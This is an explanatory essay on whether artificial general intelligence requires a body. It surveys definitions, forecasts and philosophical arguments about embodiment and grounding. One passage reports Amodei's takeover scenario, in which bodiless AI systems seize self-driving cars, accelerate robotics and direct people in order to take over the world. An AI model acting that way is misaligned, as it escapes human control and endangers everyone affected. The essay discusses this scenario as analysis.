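# Does artificial general intelligence need a body, or could a system without one accelerate science and robotics by itself?

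## What does it mean to say that AGI needs a body?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches capable people across a wide range of tasks, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does one thing. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 in a discussion of automated military production and warfare. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel brought it into wider use around 2002, and several companies now name AGI as their goal. Some researchers think such a system would need a body, because general intelligence depends on sensing and acting in the physical world. Others think a system that only reasons, writes and operates computers could be generally intelligent, and could get physical work done by directing people and machines.

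Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who returned to the company to work on its Gemini models, touched on both views in one answer at AGI House, a Silicon Valley meeting place for AI developers, in June 2026. An audience member asked him how world models, which are internal models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions, could help reach AGI. According to the transcription in Search Engine Journal's *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI*, Brin replied that he thinks of AGI as the idea that "the AI can actually improve itself". He said that other people take AGI to mean an AI that can do anything a person can do, and that they were probably more correct. Under their definition, the system has to understand and interact with the physical world, so it needs robotics, and world models become essential. The summary attached to *Sergey Brin*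 (2026), a transcript of the session dated 3 June on the site CEOInterviews.AI, gives the same two definitions. The headline of Liang (2026), *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*, a report for the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes, goes further than Brin's quoted answer, in which only one of the two definitions includes the physical world and Brin himself uses the other.

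A system could meet Brin's own definition without touching anything outside a data centre, because improving a language model mostly means writing code, running training jobs and reading the results. By its own account, Google has not yet built such a system. In October 2026 Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to make their successors. In the same week, according to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, recorded no significant end-to-end speed-up of AI research. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's working code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's corrections. The safety report is weak evidence about speed because it rests on a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists. It is more informative about what people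 still contributed, none of which was manual work: they chose research directions, designed experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes an AI that has no body but can still act on the physical world. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It works on its own for days or weeks at a time, in millions of copies, at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. It can operate existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer, order materials, give people directions, and in theory design robots for its own use. Amodei still expects the pace of the physical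 world to hold such a system back.

It is hard to say whether Amodei's bar for "powerful AI" is higher or lower than Brin's broader one. A machine with the mental and physical abilities of an ordinary adult would come close to Brin's standard of doing anything a person can do, but would fall far short of Amodei's. A brilliant system without a body could meet Amodei's standard even if it couldn't do simple physical tasks such as changing a light bulb.

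### Embodiment and grounding

Embodiment means having a body, usually a physical one, through which a system senses and acts on its surroundings. A warehouse robot has a body, while a chatbot does not. A language model that steers a robot arm over a network is somewhere in between, since it can stop controlling the arm at any moment and work on a spreadsheet instead. Simulated bodies are also harder to classify. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) counts an agent as embodied if it engages with "a physical or virtual environment" through sensing and movement, in a way that mirrors human experience. By that definition, a program that learns to walk a simulated figure around a simulated house has a body. A disembodied system runs on computers and affects the world only through text, code, networks and the people or machines it directs.

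Grounding is the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world that it stands for. A child connects the word "hot" with stoves and bathwater, while a model that has only processed text connects it with other words. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that is enough for the word to mean anything to the system. Grounding is different from embodiment, though people often treat them as the same. A system with a fixed camera and a large set of labelled photographs can connect words to things, at least loosely, without having limbs.

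### Three claims in one sentence

"AGI needs a body" can express at least three claims, and arguments about it tend to slide from one to another.

- The definition claim: physical skill is part of what the term AGI means, so a system that cannot handle objects is not AGI, however clever it is.
- The learning claim: a system has to have a body in order to become generally intelligent.
- The effects claim: a system has to have a body in order to change the world on a large scale.

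Each of these claims could be true while the other two are false. For example, the definition claim would be true if everyone agreed to reserve the word AGI for machines that can do household chores. A system that had learned everything from text and video and ran a drug company by email would then not count as AGI, even though it had become intelligent and was having large effects without a body.

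The learning claim would be true if models trained only on text never came to understand cause and effect, and only models that had spent years controlling robots did. Once one of those models had learned enough, its developers could copy it to a data centre and scrap the robots. It could then pass every written test and run the same drug company by email. It would have needed a body to learn, but would no longer need one to affect the world or to count as AGI under a purely cognitive definition.

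The effects claim could be true even if the other claims were false. This would be the case if people refused to carry out instructions from machines and kept their factories, vehicles and laboratories off the network. A system that had become highly intelligent by reading would then be AGI on a cognitive definition, but it would change very little until it had a body.

Brin's remarks concerned the definition claim. Amodei sets that claim aside by stipulating a definition, and cares mostly about effects. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats that definition word for word and considers whether millions of such systems could take over the world if they "chose" to. He calls their lack of a body the best possible counterargument. He answers that they could seize existing machines such as self-driving cars, or speed up robotics research, and that people already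 do plenty of things on behalf of someone they have never met. This is an argument from plausibility, and a critic could contest every step. But objecting that a chatbot cannot make coffee doesn't answer it, because that objection concerns the definition claim.

The learning claim is distinct from general doubts about language models. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that such models lead to human-level intelligence, bases his alternative on world models. Tan and Jaiswal observe that his work on them makes little or no mention of a body as a requirement.

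Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" treats sense organs as a possible way for a machine to learn, not as part of what it must end up able to do. Near the end, Turing considers how to start building machines that could compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. One could begin with a very abstract activity, such as playing chess, or give the machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it to understand and speak English, much as one teaches a child. He says he does not know which is right and thinks researchers should try both. His imitation game also excludes physical traits from the judging. The judge exchanges typed messages with contestants in another room, so looks, voice and dexterity do not affect the result.

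### Is physical skill part of the definition?

Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most abstract definition still in use in 2007. It covers any agent that receives observations and rewards from an environment and sends back actions. They score the agent, π, as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ in which total reward has a limit. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate K in general, so the formula is an ideal rather than a practical test. It treats a robot's cameras and motors as one channel for observations and actions, and a text terminal as another. Competence in a physical setting raises an agent's score in environments that resemble it, but the formula gives those environments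 no extra weight for being physical.

Most definitions of AGI that researchers can apply deliberately exclude physical skill. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and a "Superhuman" one does better than everyone. Morris and colleagues argued that physical ability makes a system more general but should not be a prerequisite for AGI. They added that a body might still be necessary for acquiring the knowledge that some cognitive tasks require. In the terms used above, they rejected the definition claim and left the learning claim open. A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also focuses on the mind and classifies the aspects of human cognition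 that an AGI should match.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, uses a similar standard. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* reported in February 2026 that by AGI he means a system that can exhibit all the cognitive abilities humans can. He suggests training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later. A system could pass this very difficult test without moving anything. So Brin and Hassabis mean different things by AGI, even though they work on the same models.

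*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to define AGI. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in cognitive versatility and proficiency. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Ten areas, including reasoning, working memory, vision, hearing and speed, each count for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors", so none of GPT-5's 43 missing points were for motor skill or touch. Ten of them were for long-term memory storage, where it scored zero.

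Their test does include some knowledge of the physical world, though. The sample questions include what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, whether the events in a video are physically plausible, and which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. There is also a timed measure of how well a system moves a mouse pointer. So the test covers knowledge about physical things but not the ability to handle them. Fuller versions of the theory behind the test, by Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew (who is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors), list tactile, kinaesthetic and psychomotor abilities too. Hendrycks and his co-authors chose to leave those abilities out of the test, and the theory didn't require it.

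Hendrycks and colleagues also give separate names to the things that other people call AGI. "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, which is close to what Brin himself means by AGI. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people do, which is close to the definition Brin thought more correct. Either might arrive before or after what they call AGI. Using three separate terms removes much of the disagreement between Brin's two definitions.

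Economic definitions of AGI are less clear about whether it needs a body. OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether that requires a body depends on how "most" is measured, which the Charter does not specify. If desk work makes up more than half of the value of all work, a system without a body could qualify. Counting by hours or number of workers gives more weight to cleaning, building, farming, nursing and driving, and could easily reverse the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong track records, avoided this problem in its 2026 survey by specifying occupations that are mainly non-physical. But "mainly" leaves some ambiguity, since many jobs that consist mostly of thinking and talking also involve occasionally picking something up.

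By contrast, the coffee test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an average American home, find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, and make a cup. Robots have since made coffee under easier conditions. Figure AI's humanoid learned to run a pod machine in 2024, and a robot arm at the University of Edinburgh coped with a changing kitchen in 2025, but neither task is the same as making coffee in a stranger's house. The test is appealing because almost any adult can pass it and nobody can pass it by reciting memorized answers. But it is an odd definition of general intelligence, because it would exclude people who cannot use their arms.

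Tan and Jaiswal offer the fullest argument on this side. The definition of AGI they adopt requires general-purpose learning and reasoning at or above human level, across diverse tasks and in a broad range of environments. It does not mention bodies, so they argue on other grounds. They say that robots able to do anything a person can do are probably the application that draws most people to AGI, and that a system unable to run one would be less useful. They expect the objection that planning and reasoning belong to AGI while navigation and motor control belong to robotics. They answer that the same logic could exclude vision and language too, until only abstract planning remained, and that decades of classical AI research showed that narrowing the problem this way leaves out its hard parts.

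That answer somewhat weakens the definition proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes hearing, drawing and reaction time but leaves out touch. It is hard to find a principle that justifies this selection. However, the answer does not establish that the definition should include motor control. A person who loses the use of their hands is still generally intelligent, as is a person who loses their sight or hearing. If anything, it would be more consistent to make all of these abilities optional.

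Tan and Jaiswal also argue that a body matters for proving that a system is AGI. No accepted test for AGI exists, so recognition will depend on a rough consensus among experts. Superhuman chess and high marks in law and mathematics exams did not produce that consensus. Passing written tests of common sense would convince some people, but they predict that most discerning researchers will not be convinced until an AI system has operated a robot in live, uncontrolled conditions for an extended period. The physical world is unpredictable, runs in real time and never repeats itself exactly, so a system cannot succeed there with memorised answers alone.

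This is a reasonable point about evidence, but it does not make physical skill part of general intelligence, just as a driving test is not part of knowing how to drive. Nor does the failure of chess and exams to persuade people show that only a robot would. A year of unsupervised remote work for a hundred different employers would also be live, uncontrolled and impossible to memorise. The essay is also somewhat inconsistent, since its definition of embodiment allows virtual bodies but its proposed demonstration does not.

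No experiment could settle the definition claim, because it is about how to use a word. Researchers' most detailed definitions exclude physical skill, while looser ones, such as "anything a person can do", include it. Which one to prefer depends on the purpose. Somebody who wants to know when machines could take over most jobs should count physical tasks, but somebody who wants to know when AI research could run without people has little reason to. Neither choice affects whether the learning claim or the effects claim is true.

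### The argument that AGI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science at the University of California, San Diego. According to the university's account, by Erika Johnson, they take general intelligence to require breadth across domains and real competence within them. It does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of those. They sort the evidence into tiers of increasing difficulty. The lowest is passing as human in conversation, and in a March 2025 study judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next tier includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields.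 They hold that the best language models have reached both tiers. They do not require the top tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, because it is beyond nearly all people.

They answer the objection that these models have no body with the example of Stephen Hawking, who for much of his career dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and whose intelligence nobody doubted. The example works well against the definition claim because it shows that a mind can be generally intelligent with almost no motor ability. It doesn't counter the learning claim, because Hawking grew up with a working body and fell ill at about 21. It helps a little against the effects claim, because he influenced physics and the public by having other people act for him, but he needed carers, students and publishers who were willing to do so.

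Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, reject the conclusion for reasons unrelated to bodies. They accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which originally meant robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. High scores on known tests do not establish such competence. Similar behaviour can come from quite different processes. Pigeons, for example, can learn to sort photographs by whether they contain people, and can extend the skill to new pictures, yet nobody credits them with abstract thought.

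They cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a survey in which few firms reported meaningful returns. Both concern the economy's use of AI at a particular time, and Chen and colleagues had already argued that profitability is not part of intelligence. Their stronger evidence is a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the human raters, but when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, the models tended to answer confidently, while the people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement.

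Quattrociocchi and colleagues also list what current systems lack: persistent goals, reliable reasoning over long tasks, and independence from people who frame the work and correct it. The list does not include a body, so a dependable system without one could presumably satisfy them, while a brittle model attached to a robot would not. Gary Marcus had earlier proposed a test that also did not require a body. In 2022 he named five feats that AI would not manage by 2029, and success at any three would have been enough to prove him wrong. One was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, an extension of Wozniak's test, but a system could have reached three without it.

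This is some evidence against Tan and Jaiswal's prediction about what would persuade researchers. One group said it was convinced even though no robot was involved, and the group that remained unconvinced did not ask for one. However, seven researchers are a small sample, and people who write to *Nature* about AGI are unlikely to be typical.

### Two forecasts, with and without a robot

The forecasting site Metaculus runs two long-standing questions that look like a natural experiment on the definition claim. The question about the arrival of "weakly general" AI has no physical component, while the one about the "first general AI system" includes a robotic assembly task. The forecasts below are from the site's list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026.

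| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Community forecast | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Forecasters | about 1,800 | about 1,900 |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a hard set of pronoun puzzles (Winograd schemas); 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam |
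| Other software skill | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS collection, at the first attempt |
| Physical task | None | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable actuators |

The two questions differ in almost every row of the table, so the gap of a little over four years can't be read as the extra time that robotics will take. The harder question's conversation test, two hours with an interrogator who is trying to expose the machine, is much more demanding than the easier question's Loebner-style chat. The easier question also limits the SAT papers allowed in the training data. A model trained on most of the internet would have trouble meeting that condition, and forecasters may be allowing for this technicality more than for any lack of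 ability.

A question of this kind resolves when a single system has met its last remaining criterion. Suppose one forecaster expects the model car in 2030 and the two-hour conversation test in 2032, while another expects the conversation test in 2029 and the car in 2032. Both forecast 2032, but robotics delays only the second forecast, from 2029 to 2032. The published date therefore doesn't show whether robotics is the cause of the delay. Adding a criterion also pushes the date back, even if it is no harder than the others. If two independent criteria each have a 50% chance of being met by 2030, the chance that both will be met by then is only 25%, so the median date for meeting both is later than the median date for either.

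To measure what robotics adds, Metaculus would need to ask the same forecasters two questions that differ only in the model car task. Even then, the comparison would capture only part of the difficulty of giving a system a body, because the task assumes the system has "appropriate actuators" and so tests control more than hardware.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey suggests that criteria other than physical ability can matter a lot. Its definition of AGI excludes physical occupations, yet its median expert put AGI at 2050 and its median superforecaster at 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Those dates are about fifteen years later than the Metaculus date for the question that includes a robotics task. Differences between the two groups of forecasters may explain some of the gap, but the difficulty of the criteria probably explains more. The institute required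 a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Metaculus requires a system to hold a long conversation, pass two exams and assemble a model Ferrari.

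## Does thought require a body?

The learning claim draws on a debate about minds that is much older than language models. Embodied cognition is the theory that how a creature thinks depends on its body and how it uses that body. The moderate version is that a body shapes how thinking develops, while the radical version is that bodily activity is part of thinking, much as moving one's legs is part of walking. If the radical version is true, developers could not train a mind in a robot and then copy it to a data centre, because the thinking would stop without the robot's bodily activity.

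### Skilled coping

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, made the first sustained case against AI without a body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought that people get through most of the day by skilled coping: they open doors, or stand at the right distance from someone they are talking to, without consulting any rule. His argument goes roughly like this:

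1. Intelligent behaviour depends on a background of everyday skills and on a sense of what matters in a situation.
2. Nobody can write this background out as facts and rules, because it takes further skill to tell when each rule applies.
3. People acquire the background by having bodies, with needs and weaknesses, and by growing up among other people.
4. So a machine that has no body and works from facts and rules cannot be generally intelligent.

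Premise 2 has held up well. A rule such as "tip the waiter" has exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions. Programmers who tried to give machines common sense as a list of facts never finished the list. But a language model learns regularities from examples instead of being given such a list, so the argument against it has to rest on premise 3. Dreyfus had already addressed learning from examples in the 1992 edition of his book, where he argued that a neural network would need human-like needs, emotions and bodily abilities to generalise as people do.

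The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) replies in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that a model may pick up much of Dreyfus's background from enormous amounts of text. He concedes that a pure language model has no bodily know-how, but cites work in which brief further training was enough to adapt such a model's internal representations for controlling a body. If so, knowing about an action and knowing how to do it are more closely related in these systems than Dreyfus supposed. The reply is more convincing for things people often write about, such as tipping, than for things they rarely write about, such as how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato.

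### Brooks and his robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to a similar view from engineering. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) he looked at how long evolution had taken over different abilities. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. He drew a research plan from this:

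1. Evolution spent most of its time on perception and movement, and very little on language and abstract reasoning.
2. The time that evolution took over an ability is a rough guide to how hard it is to build.
3. So perception and movement are the hard part, and reasoning should be fairly simple once they are in place.
4. So researchers should build complete creatures that act in the real world, and add more intelligent behaviour on top.

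Brooks's robots followed this plan. Their control systems had layers that each connected sensors directly to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places it could see. No layer held a full description of the room, because the robot could always look again. One robot, Herbert, went round the laboratory's offices collecting empty drinks cans.

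Part of step 3 looks right, because perception and movement have been harder to automate than chess, a pattern researchers call Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. But language models are evidence against the condition "once they are in place", since they write working programs and solve hard mathematical problems without first learning to control a body. A defender of Brooks could say that these models got their abilities from people who had bodies and wrote down what they had learned. That is a fair description, but it replaces the claim that the machine needs a body with the claim that the people it learned from needed one.

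In 1993 Brooks and his colleague Lynn Andrea Stein proposed a humanoid robot, Cog, to test the idea at a human scale. They hypothesized that human-level intelligence requires long experience of interacting with people, as infants have. They gave Cog a human shape partly so that people would respond to it naturally and it could learn from them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought they should have simulated it instead, because he regarded robotics as a software problem. Cog learned to reach for things it could see, but it never came close to the intelligence of a small child, and work on it had stopped by 2003.

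Cog's failure is weak evidence against embodiment, because it used the computers and learning methods of the 1990s and might have done better with later ones. Still, it was the best-known attempt to raise a machine like a child, and it gave no reason to think the method works, whereas the systems that eventually learned to hold a conversation did so from text.

### Is bodily activity part of thinking?

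Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch gave the radical version its classic statement in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They held that a mind does not build an inner picture of a ready-made world. A creature's world takes shape through what it can sense and do. Colour is one of their examples. Most people have three types of colour receptor and pigeons have at least four, so the two species divide up the same light differently, and neither has the uniquely correct set of colours. The general argument is something like this:

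1. What a creature perceives depends on how its body can sense and move.
2. Its concepts and reasoning grow out of repeated patterns of perceiving and acting.
3. So thinking consists of bodily activity in an environment.
4. So something without a body cannot think.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to inferences like the one from 2 to 3. They developed the objection mainly against a related idea, the extended mind, which holds that a notebook or phone can be part of its owner's mind. In their view, both positions confuse what causally supports thinking with what thinking is. Their example is the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature of the room changes. The strip and the room constantly affect each other, but the bending takes place only in the strip. Likewise, thinking could depend on the body at every moment and still take place entirely in the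 brain.

Followers of Varela can reply that this objection assumes what it needs to prove, that there is a boundary between thinking and its supports. Adams and Aizawa do propose a boundary. They hold that a process is cognitive only if it involves representations whose meaning does not come from somebody else's interpretation. Many philosophers reject that criterion, but even without it, the objection shows that premises 1 and 2 could both be true while 3 is false, so the radical version needs a further argument.

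Chalmers distinguishes the weak thesis that some thinking partly consists of bodily processes from the strong thesis that all thinking does. Only the strong thesis would rule out a thinking machine without a body, and the recent reviews he cites find the weak one much more plausible. A person's concept of red may well be partly sensory, but it is much harder to say what would be sensory about the concept of two. Even the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who argues that all human concepts have a sensory basis, allows that AI systems might have concepts without one.

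### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a different worry in 1990: what makes the symbols in a computer mean anything? Suppose somebody who knows no language at all tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every character leads to other characters, which lead to still more characters. Harnad compared it to a merry-go-round. A Chinese speaker could read the definitions, but as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts, Harnad thought that such meaning was "parasitic" on what the speaker already knew. The argument has four steps:

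1. A computer that only manipulates symbols connects them to nothing except other symbols.
2. A symbol means something to the system itself only if the system can connect it to what it stands for.
3. That connection has to come through the senses.
4. So the symbols in a system without senses mean nothing to the system itself.

Harnad thought researchers could solve the problem. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his solution, which starts from two kinds of sensory representation. Iconic representations are analogue copies of what reaches the senses, and they let a system judge how alike two inputs are. Categorical representations keep only the features that members of a category share, and they let the system recognise a horse as a horse. The names of these categories form a basic vocabulary, and the system can build everything else by combining words. In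 Harnad's example, anyone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "horse with stripes".

Harnad had in mind a robot that acts on what it senses, but even if his argument succeeds, a fixed camera might be enough. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey, goes further and calls the symbol grounding problem ill-posed, because the problem rests on the old assumption that minds are systems of formal symbols. Language models don't fit that assumption very well, since they work with long lists of numbers that reflect how people use words. But those numbers come from text, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies Harnad's conclusion to text on the grounds that written words are ungrounded symbols too.

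### Would adding a body supply understanding?

Harnad built on a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined himself in a closed room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to choose which Chinese characters to pass back. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because he was doing everything a computer running the program would do.

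One response, the "robot reply", is that the room lacks a body, and that the program would understand Chinese if it controlled a robot that could see through cameras, walk about and pick things up. Searle pointed out that this reply already concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols, since it adds a causal connection to the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He follows the rule book as before and still understands no Chinese.

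Harnad did not accept that Searle's argument works against every robot. A camera turns light into signals by a physical process, not by following rules as a program does. If that kind of sensing is part of what makes a robot understand, then Searle is doing only part of the robot's work, and his failure to understand is little evidence about whether the whole robot understands. Searle's supporters can answer that the camera doesn't understand anything either.

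Searle's argument does not show that a body makes the difference to whether a program understands. If the argument is sound, it is a problem for both sides of the dispute about bodies, because a program that understands nothing in a data centre will also understand nothing in a humanoid robot. It therefore gives no support to researchers who want to build AGI by adding a body. If it is unsound, a major argument against understanding in programs without bodies fails.

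### The octopus and the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought this debate up to date in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages along an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself. Bender and Koller used the story to support an argument about systems that learn only from text:

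1. The meaning of an utterance is a relation between its form and what the speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. A system that learns only from text has access to the form alone.
3. Nobody can work out a relation between two things from only one of them.
4. So such a system cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus could get by in small talk but would fail when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, or how to fend off an angry bear with only some sticks, because it would not know what the words referred to. This looked plausible in 2020, when the language model they tried on the bear question gave useless answers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that language models now often gave plausible answers to such questions, and they changed the story so that the islanders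 might never notice the swap.

The change makes the argument less relevant to AGI. The original octopus would eventually fail at something, but the new one never fails and lacks a kind of meaning that no conversation could detect. A definition of AGI based on performance would not exclude it. The argument is also about text, not bodies. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data included something besides form, such as photographs with the words.

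Coelho Mollo and Millière think that much of the confusion comes from using the word "grounding" for five different things. They illustrate each with the word "dog":

- Referential grounding connects the word to actual dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to the system's own sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
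- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they make sure that they mean the same thing by it.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts about dogs.

They argue that only referential grounding escapes Harnad's merry-go-round, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. Harnad's own solution has the same problem, since linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog doesn't explain what makes the image about dogs.

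Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and every movement they make. Millions of people have one from birth, and a neural network learns from the recordings to predict what comes next. The network would have extensive sensorimotor grounding but, like a language model, it would have learned only from data that people produced by interacting with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, and that the network would probably perform better, but they consider this a difference of degree.

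On one view, something comes to represent the world through its causal connections and history. Nerve cells in the visual part of the brain represent edges because edges cause them to fire and because evolution selected them for detecting edges. A text model is causally connected to the world through the people who wrote the text. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they learned the word from others.

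The history is harder to find, because a model's immediate task is to predict the next word, and it can do that well or badly whatever the world is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those ranked highly. Truthfulness is one of the usual criteria. They argue that this training gives the model the function of saying true things about the world, so a false answer counts as a failure to represent the world correctly.

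This step is open to challenge because people can only reward what they believe to be true, so one could equally say that the model acquires the function of satisfying its raters. But evolution has a similar problem, since it selects for survival and not accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, yet their reactions are still about predators. They claim that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's states to be about the world, but they don't claim that language models understand anything.

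### A thinker with no senses

Chalmers takes on a more general argument, which he finds behind many criticisms of language models:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

He doubts premise 1, because text input could count as a kind of sense. But he mainly challenges premise 2, by asking whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and has no mental imagery. The idea goes back to the floating man of Avicenna, an eleventh-century Persian philosopher. The floating man comes into existence fully formed in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and still knows that he exists.

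Chalmers finds it easy to conceive of a machine that does nothing except arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and going on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that whatever one can coherently conceive of is possible unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise. He looks for such a reason in theories that tie thought to sensation, the environment, tools, the body and action. He finds the weak version of each theory plausible, but only the strong version would rule out the machine. His argument covers every possible thinker, so he can accept that no actual person has ever thought without having had senses, and that a human born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think.

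A pure thinker could think about logic, numbers, causes and itself, and could speculate that something outside it causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp red, loudness or dancing, and its idea of space would be only mathematical. Adding language would help a great deal. From enough sentences about Barack Obama, it could come to think about him, as people can think about someone they know of only from newspapers. But it would still know red only as a scientist would who had read everything about colour and never seen any.

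Chalmers presents his case as a challenge to opponents, not a proof. If it works, it defeats the claim that thought requires sensation. It leaves open whether anyone could build a thinker without sensation, how good it would be at practical problems, and whether giving it a body would speed up development. These are mostly engineering questions, and what philosophers can conceive of is a poor guide to them.

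### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept that intelligence needs a connection to something outside the system, but deny that the connection has to be physical. They define grounding as what gives symbols consistent meanings that depend on something outside the symbols, and embodiment as "spatial presence in the physical world". A computer takes up space, but they do not count a program running on it as embodied, because the program would do the same thing on different hardware.

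They take five established definitions of intelligence from psychology and computer science, and extract four properties. They claim that anything with all four would be intelligent under each of the five definitions. The argument then goes as follows:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causality and learns from experience.
2. Motivation requires the agent to rank some situations as better than others. Symbols come with no such ranking, so it has to come from outside them. This takes grounding but not a body.
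3. Prediction requires neither. Language models predict text extremely well from statistical patterns alone.
4. To understand causality, an agent has to act and observe what changes. Its surroundings need consistent rules, but they can be digital.
5. To learn from experience, an agent needs a ranking of outcomes, as in step 2, and a way of finding better ones. Programs already manage this in Go and in the search for new algorithms.
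6. So an agent without a body could have all four properties, and would be intelligent.

They add that prediction alone would not satisfy any of the five definitions. They conclude that intelligence needs grounding because the other three properties all need it.

The argument depends mostly on step 1. None of the four properties is physical, so it is not very surprising that an agent could have them without a body. Ma and Narayanan consider the objection that physical intuition, such as a feeling for how objects fall or balance, requires a body. They answer that this may be true, but that intelligence means mastery of one's environment, and an agent in a digital environment does not need physical intuition. Anyone who thinks a *general* intelligence should know what happens when you pull the bottom book out of a pile will want to add a fifth property. Legg and Hutter's definition, one of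 the five that Ma and Narayanan use, requires success in "a wide range of environments", and it is not clear that digital environments are a wide enough range.

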